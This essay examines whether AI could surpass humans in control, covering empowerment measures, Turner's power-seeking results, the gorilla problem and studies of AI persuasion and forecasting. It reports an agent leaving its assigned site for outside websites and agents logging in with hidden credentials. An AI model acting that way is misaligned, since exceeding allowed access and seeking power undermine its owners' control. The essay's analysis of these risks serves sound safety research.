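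E = max I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of actions and S is what the agent perceives after the last of them. I(A; S) is their *mutual information*, the average amount someone would learn about A by seeing only S. The maximum is taken over every possible way of choosing the actions, including choosing some more often than others. An agent whose actions make no difference to what it perceives has zero empowerment.

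The maximum matters when many actions do the same thing. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 with the same result and one with a different result. If the agent chose evenly among them, it would nearly always get the common result, and its actions would carry only about 0.08 bits. If it chose the one different action half the time, its actions would carry 1 bit, the right value for an agent with two real choices.

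Unreliable actions reduce empowerment. Suppose a lever has two positions, each of which should light a different lamp. If the lever always works, it gives 1 bit of empowerment. If the wrong lamp comes on one time in ten, it gives 0.53 bits. If the wrong lamp comes on half the time, it gives nothing, because the lever's position has no influence on which lamp lights.

In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also called *Empowerment*, derive this from the fact that mutual information is the uncertainty about S minus the uncertainty that remains once A is known. When each action sequence has exactly one result, no uncertainty remains, so empowerment is the greatest possible uncertainty about S. The uncertainty is greatest when every reachable state is equally likely, and it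 then equals that logarithm.

Suppose an agent on a large square grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay put. It has 25 possible sequences of two actions, but many lead to the same place. North then east ends where east then north does, and north then south ends where staying put twice does. Away from walls, the agent can reach 13 cells: its own, the four next to it, and eight that are two steps away. The agent can still try to walk into a wall, but it stays where it is.

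| Where the agent starts | Cells it can reach in two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| In the open | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Against one wall | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Walled in on all sides | 1 | 0 bits |

The result depends on how far ahead one looks. If the grid has 100 cells, an agent in the corner can reach any of them within 18 steps, so over 18 steps it has the same 6.64 bits as an agent in the middle, and the corner is a disadvantage only over fewer steps.

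How much control an agent has also depends on which outcomes count as different. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand has a different result from turning it with the right. The results differ only if one includes how the hands feel, as well as what happens to the page. They count any difference the agent itself can perceive. This keeps the measure independent of an outside observer, but it fits poorly with the idea of controlling the world. By this definition, a factory owner who never learns what her chimneys do to a nearby lake has no control over the lake.

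Empowerment also ignores what the agent would actually do, which is a more serious difficulty for equating control with intelligence. Salge and colleagues stress that it measures only potential influence. They ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew, and most people would say yes even if they had no bottle to open. A person who owns one has the option of using it, whether or not she ever does. The maximum in the formula also picks the best way of choosing actions, even if the agent could never work it out. A chess champion and a toddler who stand in the same corner and can walk equally well both have 2.58 bits. Empowerment describes an agent's body and situation, and has to be combined with something else to describe the agent's mind.

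### Keeping options open

One way to combine them is to define an intelligent agent as one that moves towards situations with many options. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) proposed a physical version of this idea in *Causal Entropic Forces*. Gizmodo described it as the conjecture that intelligent behaviour emerges from an agent's effort to secure its future freedom of action.

Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, and Freer, a mathematician, consider all the paths a system could follow from its present state over some period. They define the *causal path entropy* of the state as the diversity of those paths. They then imagine a force that pushes the system towards neighbouring states with higher causal path entropy, and simulate what it would do to some simple objects:

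- A particle in a box moved to the centre, the point farthest from the walls.
- A cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole upright and kept it balanced. From there the cart needs less energy to swing the pole to any other angle.
- A large disc, standing for an animal, knocked a small disc into a tube that was too narrow for the large one. This freed another small disc inside, which the large disc could then push around.
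- Two discs in separate compartments pulled on both ends of a string at the same time, and so brought a third disc within reach of both.

Wissner-Gross and Freer modelled the last two on puzzles that psychologists use to test tool use and cooperation in chimpanzees and other animals. They gave the discs no goal beyond the force itself.

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis attacked the proposal in a *New Yorker* article that the blog phymath999 reposted in 2014. They called the physics "make-believe" because no law of nature makes an unaided cart balance a pole. They also thought that Wissner-Gross and Freer had picked cases that suited the theory. An ape offered a grape or a cucumber takes the grape at once instead of keeping its options open. People deliberately give up options when they marry, and this doesn't make them irrational or stupid. A defender could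 reply that marriage opens other options, but Marcus and Davis say that such replies require a new story in every case about what counts as an option.

The science writer Philip Ball partly defended the work in *Stuck in the middle again* (2013). Physicists often ask how a system would behave under an invented rule, and Ball thought this rule worth exploring. But he agreed that a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's company, Entropica, went much too far in claiming that the software could reproduce complex human behaviour and earn money trading stocks.

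Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, also challenges the mathematics, arguing that if time moves in small steps and chance disturbs the system equally everywhere, every starting point has equally diverse futures. The force is then zero, so nothing pushes the particle to the centre of its box. Kappen allows an exception when the walls absorb whatever hits them, because paths that end at a wall are then not counted. Whether the behaviour appears at all may therefore depend on how the walls work, which supports Marcus and Davis's suspicion that the results depend largely on the set-up.

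Causal path entropy also counts diversity that the agent doesn't cause. A leaf in a storm could end up almost anywhere, so its possible paths are very diverse, but it controls none of them. Empowerment avoids this by counting only the differences that the agent's actions make.

But the objection about grapes and marriage also applies to empowerment. Salge and colleagues concede that an agent which maximises empowerment will not seek out a desired state that offers few options. They claim only that having options is a good way to prepare when one doesn't yet know what one will need. That seems right, and it makes options useful because one will eventually want to choose among them. A student who doesn't know what she wants to do may be wise to choose a degree that leads to many careers, but if she then refuses every job because each would rule out others, she is no longer acting intelligently.

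### Power as average success over many goals

Counting options treats them all as equally valuable. Someone with eight dreadful job offers has 3 bits of choice, while someone who can only accept or refuse one excellent offer has 1 bit. Most people would prefer to be the second person. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, avoid this by defining power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. (The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the word more broadly, for the ability to modify one's environment, whatever that ability comes from.)

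Turner and colleagues represent a goal as a reward for each state of the world. They take many such goals, work out how well the best possible behaviour would do at each, and average the results:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, R(s) is the reward for being in it, and V*(s) is the total reward the agent would collect by acting in the best possible way from s onward. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. E is the average over goals. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent gets it just for being where it already is, which takes no control. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. Without it, the total could grow without limit as γ approached 1.

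Suppose a goal assigns every state a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state gets that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one gets 2/3 on average. With three states to choose from it gets 3/4, and with four it gets 4/5. Each extra option adds less than the last, because the agent probably has a good one already.

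The average can also reflect how good the options are. If decent pay counts for a lot under nearly all the goals, a person with one excellent job offer has more power than a person with eight dreadful ones. But someone has to decide which goals to include, and the choice can reverse the result. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal considered is to be dead, a dead agent has the most power possible.

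Their answer is to look for comparisons that hold for most collections of goals. If one state offers an agent a counterpart to everything it can do from another state, and something more, then most ways of assigning rewards give the first state at least as much power. They use such comparisons to prove that in many environments most goals make it optimal to seek power. This works better than Legg and Hutter's reference machines, since some comparisons hold for almost any choice of weights. Many others still depend on the goals, such as whether a surgeon or a farmer has more power, because each can do things the other can't.

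Turner's measure, like empowerment, is unsuitable as a definition of intelligence because it does not depend on how well the agent actually behaves. V* is what the best possible behaviour would achieve, so a fool and a genius in the same situation have the same POWER. Universal intelligence measures how well a given agent does in many environments, whereas POWER measures how well a perfect agent would do at many goals in a given situation.

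### Estimating the empowerment of language models

To learn about an agent's mind, we have to look at the control it gains through its own choices. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measure this control in AI agents built on language models. They replace the maximum in the formula with the agent's actual behaviour and call the result *effective empowerment*. It is how much, on average, knowing an agent's next action helps predict its future when its present situation is already known.

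This is hard to calculate from text. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state, but a program that counts strings would treat them as two. Song and colleagues therefore use a language model to turn each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then train a network to score how well a later observation fits the present one, both with and without the action. Their estimate is the average difference between the two scores.

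They first tested the method on two games where they could also calculate the answer directly. In one, an agent walked around a five-by-five grid with boxes in it. In the other, the Tower of Hanoi, it moved four discs of different sizes between three rods without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The estimates ranked the states in nearly the same order as the direct calculation, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. An agent shut in by immovable boxes scored very low, one with an open route scored higher, and one that could push the boxes scored highest.

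When Song and colleagues stopped telling an agent to reason step by step before acting, its effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting the agent remember its last three steps raised it from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. In both games, agents with more effective empowerment tended to reach more of their goals, and sooner. Effective empowerment, unlike empowerment proper, therefore depends on how well an agent thinks.

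The results were less consistent on WebArena, a set of imitation websites where agents carry out everyday tasks. Across the four models tested, effective empowerment correlated closely with success on three of the four sites. It didn't on the shopping site, perhaps because the hard part there was reasoning about prices rather than finding the right page. On the imitation of Reddit, a model called Qwen did badly at its tasks but had high effective empowerment. In 40% of its attempts, Qwen went to outside websites, such as the real Reddit, where it exercised control over things that had nothing to do with its task.

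The method failed more badly in a test of customer service. On airline problems, effective empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 bits for the small version of Qwen to 0.71 for the medium and 0.74 for the large. On retail problems, where all three failed at least 93% of the time, the order reversed. The smaller models made up invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message. Because these commands determined what the models saw next, they counted as control, even though they didn't help solve the problems.

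The most striking result came from a test in which Song and colleagues hid a username and password on a website and left the agents to find them. One agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. When an agent typed a valid password, its estimated empowerment averaged 0.154 bits, against −0.112 for an invalid one. The estimate can be negative even though true mutual information can't. Nobody had told the program that passwords were important. Song and colleagues suggest using the method to spot AI agents that are gaining access to more than their owners intended.

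If intelligence is defined as effective empowerment, an agent that always takes the same action in a given situation scores zero, even if that action is the right one and greatly changes the environment. This is because seeing the action adds nothing to what the situation already reveals. The agents in these experiments avoided a zero score largely because Song and colleagues gave them many different goals, which led them to act differently in the same situation. The score therefore partly reflects the variety of the goals.

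None of this shows whether AI has surpassed humans in control. Song and colleagues didn't test people, although they guess a person who understood the rules would cope better than the models did as the puzzles grew. The models they used, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also well behind the best models of 2026. Song and colleagues add that their measure misses influence over what others believe and decide, which may be the main way a system that mostly talks to people could affect the world.

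### The prisoner, the heir and the microbe

If we define intelligence simply as control over the environment, a brilliant mathematician in solitary confinement has very little of it. She can walk a few steps, choose whether to eat, and shout. A dull guard with keys can do far more. If the mathematician is released, her control will increase enormously, but nobody would say that she has become more intelligent.

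The heir to a great fortune is the opposite case. He can buy a newspaper, close a factory or have a house built on any continent, even if he has never done anything clever. A foolish heir can also keep this control for a long time if he hires people to look after his money, because his lawyers and other advisers then supply much of the intelligence needed to preserve it.

More than two billion years ago, microbes that gave off oxygen as waste began to change the Earth's whole atmosphere, an effect few humans have matched. They are a counterexample to the view that intelligence is having a large effect, but not to the view that it is control. By the standard of empowerment, the microbes had almost no control over the atmosphere, because they had no way of making a different one and none of them could perceive what was happening to the air as a whole.

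The prisoner and the heir are harder to explain away. The natural fix is to compare agents in the same circumstances. We could put the mathematician and the heir in identical cells, or give them identical fortunes, see which of them ends up with more control, and repeat this in many kinds of circumstances. That would be a reasonable test of intelligence, but it would measure how well each of them reaches one particular goal, gaining control, across a wide range of environments, which makes it a special case of Legg and Hutter's definition.

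Defining intelligence as control also creates a logical problem. If "intelligent" just meant "in control", the premise that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent would mean only that humans are in control because they are in control. For the premise to be an explanation that could be true or false, intelligence must be defined without reference to control.

### When two agents share a world

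Control still matters in its own right because many people fear losing it. It also differs from a test score in a way that affects what "surpassing" humans means.

Suppose Ann can spend the evening in the room she is in or in any of three others. She has four options, or 2 bits. If Ben locks her door, she has one option, or 0 bits. On Turner's measure, with random rewards for each room, her power falls from 4/5 to 1/2. Ann is as clever as before and would do just as well in an exam, and if Ben sat it too, they could both get full marks. But if Ben can decide whether the door is open regardless of what Ann does, Ann can't decide it. Control over the same thing can be *rival*, meaning that one agent having it prevents another from having it.

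What Ann can do therefore depends on how Ben behaves. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the original formula, written for one agent, doesn't extend directly to several that interact. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) considers a person and a robot, and treats the robot's behaviour as part of the person's environment. The person's empowerment is then the most control she could have, given what the robot does.

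By this measure, Ann has 2 bits of control if Ben never locks the door and 0 if he always does. If he tosses a coin each evening to decide, and she has to choose a room before she can find out the result, she has about 0.81 bits. She would have 1 bit on average if he told her the result first, so his unpredictability alone reduces her control.

Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest viewing agents driven by the force they propose as "competing to consume future histories", much as living things compete for food. The comparison fits some cases, but the total amount of control isn't fixed. Ben gains at most 1 bit of choice from being able to lock the door or leave it open, while Ann loses 2 bits if he locks it. People can also destroy control without anyone gaining it, for example by throwing away the only key.

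The claim that AI surpasses humans in control can therefore mean two things. It could mean that AI systems have more options than people do, while people keep all the options they have now. A system that ran a fleet of probes around Saturn might be in this position, since no one else is operating there. Or it could mean that AI systems decide matters that people used to decide. If a system can switch a city's electricity on or off regardless of what the engineers do, the engineers have lost control of the electricity. Taking full control of a power grid displaces whoever had it, unlike outscoring every human on a test, which leaves their scores unchanged.

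Cooperation can increase both sides' options at once. In Wissner-Gross and Freer's string puzzle, neither disc could reach the object alone, but both could once they pulled together. Similarly, if Ben built four more rooms and left every door open, Ann would have eight rooms to choose from, or 3 bits, which is more than she had before she met him. But this figure depends on Ben keeping the doors open. If he still has the key, he can reduce her to one room whenever he likes.

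## Whether human control comes from intelligence, tools or cooperation

Wild gorillas are in Ann's position. Their survival over the next century depends largely on what people do about logging, mining, hunting and disease, and very little on what the gorillas do. In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell uses their situation to warn about AI. Gorillas and humans descend from common ancestors, but humans became more intelligent and now decide how much forest gorillas get. Russell's *gorilla problem* is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

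The argument doesn't assume that machines would be hostile, since people who destroy gorillas' habitat to make farmland usually have nothing against gorillas. But even if Bostrom is right that humans don't owe their control to muscles, tools and cooperation could also explain it, not only intelligence. An unarmed man who meets a gorilla alone has hardly any control over it. He would need a rifle, which he couldn't make by himself, or a national park, which takes a government to set up. Critics therefore object that the argument's proponents credit individual minds with what culture built.

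### What culture built

The timing supports the critics, because if individual intelligence were enough to give humans control, they should have gained it much sooner. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago and for most of that time has had brains about as large as ours. People began to farm only about 12,000 years ago, and for nearly all the time before that they had little control over whether gorillas survived.

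Joseph Henrich, a Harvard anthropologist, argues that human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities and networks across generations (*What Makes Humans Smart?*, Harvard Magazine, 2023). Researchers call the result *cumulative culture*. Each generation learns what the last one knew, adds a little, and passes on more than any one person could have worked out alone. Henrich thinks culture even changed the human body. Cooking partly digests food before anyone eats it, which is why people have much smaller stomachs than expected for a primate of their size.

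In his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich tells the story of Robert Burke and William Wills, explorers who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people made flour from a fern called nardoo. Burke and Wills were presumably as intelligent as the Yandruwandha, but they didn't know all the steps that make nardoo safe to eat, and they grew weaker eating it until they died.

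In a story like this, we can't separate the effect of culture from everything else that went wrong on the expedition. Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues tried to isolate that effect experimentally in *Sociality Influences Cultural Complexity* (2014). They gave beginners a task in an image-editing program and had them pass on what they learned to a new set of beginners, for ten "generations". Some learners could learn from one person in the previous generation, and others from five. With one teacher, the last generation was no better than the first. With five, people kept improving, and everyone in the last generation outperformed all those who had one teacher. A second experiment started with people trained to tie difficult knots. Later generations lost the skill faster with one teacher than with five.

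But gorillas also live in groups and have had just as long to accumulate a culture, so something about individual humans must make the difference. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On problems about space, quantities and causes, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans about 59%. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children got about 74% right and the apes between 33 and 36%. The social tests probably favoured the children, because the experimenter was human. Even so, the near tie on the physical problems is striking, given how much more control humans have over the world than chimpanzees do.

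The premise that humans dominate because they are more intelligent therefore looks partly right. A mental difference seems to matter, but much of it is an ability to learn from others, and it gave humans control over other species only after they had accumulated a lot of knowledge.

This complicates Russell's comparison, but it isn't very reassuring about machines. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they start with much of the knowledge that people took thousands of generations to build. If developers save what one copy of a program learns, they can give it to every other copy at once, whereas each human child has to start again. The models lack knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as how to prepare nardoo, which Burke could not have found in a library in 1861.

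### Cooperation among strangers

Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian, gives a different explanation in *Sapiens* (2011). He claims that humans control the world because they alone can cooperate flexibly in very large numbers. Ants cooperate in large numbers, but rigidly and mostly with relatives. Chimpanzees cooperate flexibly, but only with a few others they know well. Humans can cooperate flexibly with millions of strangers because they believe in the same stories, and Harari counts money, nations, gods and companies among these stories. He argues that one person, or even ten, would have no great advantage over the same number of chimpanzees, and that the difference appears in groups larger than about 150, where people can no longer all know one another.

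Harari supports this claim with examples rather than measurements, and it seems hard to test separately from Henrich's account, because large groups accumulate more knowledge, and some of that knowledge, such as writing and law, helps them grow larger. Cooperation also cannot wholly replace intelligence as an explanation, because some cooperation requires intelligence. To accept a banknote from a stranger, for example, a person has to understand that other strangers will accept it later.

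If Harari is right, a machine might also gain control by getting enough people to cooperate with it, even if it had no body and couldn't design better weapons than people can. An AI system's skill at persuasion may therefore matter more for control than its skill at mathematics.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than the critics of the gorilla argument. They want to stop discussing AI's effects in terms of intelligence altogether. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

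1. Intelligence is not well defined as a comparison between species, and nobody can measure it on a single scale.
2. What matters for AI's effects is power, the ability to modify one's environment.
3. Humans have gained power mainly through knowledge and technology, while their biology has changed little.
4. AI is another technology that people can use to gain power.
5. So there is no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with AI's help.

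Aeon's *Why intelligence exists only in the eye of the beholder* describes intelligence as a label for a jumble of independent traits that helped our ancestors thrive, and adds that most life succeeds without it. Grasses, for example, have spread across very different environments without planning anything. This is a good reason not to treat success as proof of intelligence, but grasses have little control, since people decide whether a field grows wheat or becomes a car park.

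*AI as Normal Technology* supports the third step by treating modern humans as already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology, because of their accumulated tools rather than any improvement in their brains. A farmer with a tractor can do in a morning what would have taken his ancestors weeks, though buying the tractor did not make him more intelligent.

The gorilla argument differs from this one at the fourth step. A tractor adds to a farmer's power because he can steer it. An AI system likewise adds to people's power only as long as they can direct it, and Russell doubts that they can. Narayanan and Kapoor address this in a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They write that many limits on the power of AI systems are, and should be, external to those systems, so that a system can't remove them by improving its own design. They also think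 people can control AI without giving it human values, and that doing so doesn't look particularly hard. If they are right, AI is a tool in the sense the argument needs, but defining power as the thing that matters doesn't establish who will have it.

### The supersized machine

The writer Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect AI to advance much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do, and answered them in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Their favourite reply to the claim that intelligence can't be compared is a parody, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017). In it, Garfinkel and colleagues pretend to refute the prominent scientists who believe that machines may one day be as large as humans, using seven arguments all closely modelled on arguments against superintelligent machines.

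One of the seven arguments is that size has no single measure. The AI Futures Project gives its own examples of this. A snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is longer than a person but much thinner. By weight, a hot-air balloon seems to have negative size, and by mass, a black hole a millimetre across can be as large as a planet. Another argument is that humans can enlarge themselves. A third is that a human together with a machine is always larger than the machine alone, so a person standing on a train is larger than the train.

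The AI Futures Project argues that large differences in intelligence can be recognized despite these difficulties, just as a jumbo jet is recognizably larger than a human. Nobody can settle whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but he was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew. If the world had so far contained only tree shrews and Mozart were due in a few years, it would be sensible to describe him as "more intelligent".

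The parody does refute the inference from "there is no single scale" to "nothing can be far ahead". If one thing exceeds another on every reasonable scale, we don't have to choose between the scales. A jumbo jet is bigger than any person whether we compare length, width, height or weight. Unclear cases such as the snake arise when the scales give different rankings. So if an AI system were ahead of people on every cognitive ability anyone could name, the lack of a definition of intelligence would be no reason to deny that it had surpassed them.

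The joke about size doesn't show that AI's abilities all exceed ours, or that they will. Length, height and weight are fairly well correlated in most everyday objects, but Deep Blue showed that a machine can be far better than people at one task and useless at others. A machine with very uneven abilities would be more like a snake than a jumbo jet, and whether it surpassed us would depend on the measure.

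The parody also doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's point about power. Jumbo jets are larger than humans, but humans own them, fly them and scrap them. If intelligence is like size, machines could surpass humans in intelligence without humans losing control. Defenders of the gorilla argument have to show that intelligence gives power in a way that size doesn't.

Adding a person's judgement to a machine's can make the combined judgement worse, so the joke about the person on the train, where adding the person always makes the total larger, is too generous to humans. University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes a contest in which forecasters predicted which of two ventures would do better. The best human results were right in three comparisons out of five, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in nearly four out of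 five. Combining human and AI judgements was less accurate than using the AI alone, which the researchers call the "augmentation trap".

A person can always avoid the trap by accepting the machine's answer. People with AI can then do at least as well as AI alone, as Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion requires. But people who do this add nothing to the accuracy, so it would be odd to cite their performance as proof that AI had not surpassed human judgement.

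### How much room there is above the best humans

Even if the idea of superhuman intelligence makes sense, there might not be much to gain from it. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan, describes three kinds of limit on human performance. In chess the limit is computational, and a faster machine can go far beyond people. In writing the limit is intrinsic to the task. In medical research it is a lack of knowledge that someone has to get by experiment. Narayanan argues that most tasks aren't like chess.

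On this basis, he and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and especially when they have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argued that much of the error in both areas is unavoidable because the events are partly a matter of chance, and that humans are already close to the lowest error possible.

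The AI Futures Project accepts that there are limits but sees no reason to expect them at the human level. The best forecaster in a village of 100 people will usually lose to the best in a city of a million. The project argues that a cautious observer around 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did better, and teams and methods for combining their forecasts came later. The project adds that evolution on the African savannah did not select people for accuracy in forecasting contests.

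The post *the super is in the equipment not the intelligence* reports a similar argument, based on hardware, from Shane Legg, who said that human intelligence is "absolutely not" a natural ceiling. Neurons fire 100 to 200 times a second, while silicon chips run at billions of cycles a second. The brain uses about 20 watts, while AI data centres use hundreds of megawatts.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the point about evolution doesn't address their argument. They say human ability grows with better polling, training and tools, including AI, rather than being fixed by biology. An advance in AI can therefore raise people's ability as well as AI's. They claim that forecasting needs little computation, so a trained team with simple tools can already extract almost all the information in the data.

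This position is coherent, but it depends heavily on what counts as a "simple" tool. A spreadsheet for averaging forecasts surely does. If a chatbot does too, the humans can copy the AI's answers, and the prediction can hardly fail. The prediction is testable only if the humans' tools are much weaker than the AI they are competing against.

### Persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral, and the persuaders' scores are the changes in rating beyond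 that group's.

Hackenburg and colleagues sought out skilled human opponents for the AI. They held a four-round persuasion tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of the debaters later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. For a third experiment, the researchers hired professional canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers.

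| Human persuaders | Number | Change in rating, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's top performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters was measured in the experiment they took part in, where the AI did slightly better than it did on average. No individual was more persuasive than the AI either. The best human persuader, one of the coached debaters, moved people by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

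The AI won largely by writing more. It sent 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to send 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7. The slower AI also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the different groups of humans and AI systems, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. When more of the claims were false, people were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

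These results fit Narayanan's framework, but they may count against his view of persuasion. The debaters were as persuasive as the machine word for word, so they may have been near the limit of what 50 words can do. But they were not near the limit over a whole conversation because they couldn't recall and type facts fast enough, which makes text-based persuasion somewhat like chess.

But none of these three experiments tests the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, because changing one's rating of a policy isn't the same as acting against one's own interest. The fourth experiment comes closer. In it, 2,547 people talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity since 2016. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased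 the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The people in this experiment did act, by giving up money. In the narrowest sense this was against their interest, but few of us would describe giving a pound to a children's charity that way. We would say it of someone who gave a stranger her password or put her savings into a fraud, where she has much more to lose and more reason to be suspicious. Testing that would require skilled human con artists and real losses for the people being persuaded, and no ethics committee is likely to approve such an experiment. The prediction is about trained humans, and the debaters and canvassers were trained, but they worked alone and had no tools during the conversations. The prediction is made most confidently for teams with tools.

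The prediction about persuasion still holds as worded, but the reason behind it looks much weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to gain little over trained people because they thought those people were already near the limit, but trained people were not near it in the kind of persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues could measure.

It is less clear how much control such an advantage brings. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about giving. The participants had also agreed to chat with a stranger, which most voters do not. To have lasting influence, an AI system would probably have to talk to people repeatedly.

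### Forecasting

Forecasting contests usually use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning scores 0.09 if the candidate wins and 0.49 if the candidate loses. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score lets us define unavoidable error exactly. If an event has a 70% chance, given everything anyone could know, the best possible forecast is 70%, and its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecaster who says 90% can expect 0.25. The extra 0.04 is the square of her 20-percentage-point error. She can remove that part by forecasting better, but even greater intelligence can't remove the other 0.21.

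Nobody knows how much of a forecaster's average score is unavoidable error. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists scores published in 2024 on ForecastBench, a standing test of forecasts about real events. Superforecasters scored 0.096. The best language model scored 0.122 when it could see the forecasts of a human crowd and 0.136 when it couldn't. If nearly all of the superforecasters' 0.096 was unavoidable, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that there is almost no room left to improve, but if half of it was avoidable, a better forecaster could do much better than any human has.

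The amount of unavoidable error also depends on what information the forecaster has. Someone guessing how a covered coin landed will be wrong about half the time, unless they have looked under the hand. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this when they say that better polling leads to better forecasts. But an AI system might get more out of existing information, for instance by reading every local newspaper in a country before an election. Whether that would help much is an empirical question, and theory gives little reason to be confident either way.

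Models have improved since 2024, and Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports that AI forecasters are now close to the accuracy of the top humans and improving rapidly. It expects that within a year or two AI will either level off at or slightly above the human level, which would suggest that people were already near the limit of what is predictable, or continue far beyond it. This doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since AI has only come close to the best humans and hasn't outperformed them. But the prediction now faces a real test, because it held for earlier models simply because they were clearly worse forecasters than people.

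The AI beat human experts by a wide margin in the contest over technology ventures, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because picking successful businesses isn't geopolitics. The result is more of a problem for the general idea behind the prediction, that trained people with some help will stay level with AI wherever chance plays a large part. The fate of a new company seems to depend heavily on chance.

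Even the right kind of contest may not settle whether an AI is "meaningfully" better than a human team. *Foresight Arena* estimates that on busy prediction markets, where many informed traders have already pooled what they know, a forecaster's possible advantage over the market is only about 0.01 to 0.03 on the Brier score. Suppose an AI beats a human team by 0.02 on average, and the difference typically varies by about 0.15 from question to question. The organisers would need about 225 independent questions for the advantage to be twice its standard error. They would learn very little from a contest with 30 questions. Even if they did establish a difference of 0.02, both sides could still claim to have been right, because Narayanan and Kapoor never said how large a meaningful difference is.

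### One machine, or many

The persuasion experiments compare one AI with one person at a time. But gorillas lost control of their forests to whole human societies. For machines to take control from us in the same way, all their copies and equipment together would have to outdo human institutions, which have equipment of their own.

The economist Glen Weyl argues that we should already treat human collectives, such as corporations and democracies, as superintelligent, since they can do things far beyond any of their members. Airbus can build an airliner, for example, though no single person knows how. On this view, a mind greater than any individual's would be nothing new, and we could ask how people have managed the existing ones. They have used elections, courts, competition and unions, with mixed success.

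Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence excludes companies. This is reasonable if we want to know what a mind can do in a conversation, but less so if we want to know who decides what happens to a forest, because companies and governments are the main candidates and one brilliant person has little influence.

Weyl's comparison is only partly reassuring. A company depends on people at every step, and they can refuse orders, leave, go on strike or talk to a journalist. This is one of the main reasons companies and governments can't do whatever they like. An organisation that replaced most of its staff with AI systems would lose much of that restraint, even if it kept the same owners and goals.

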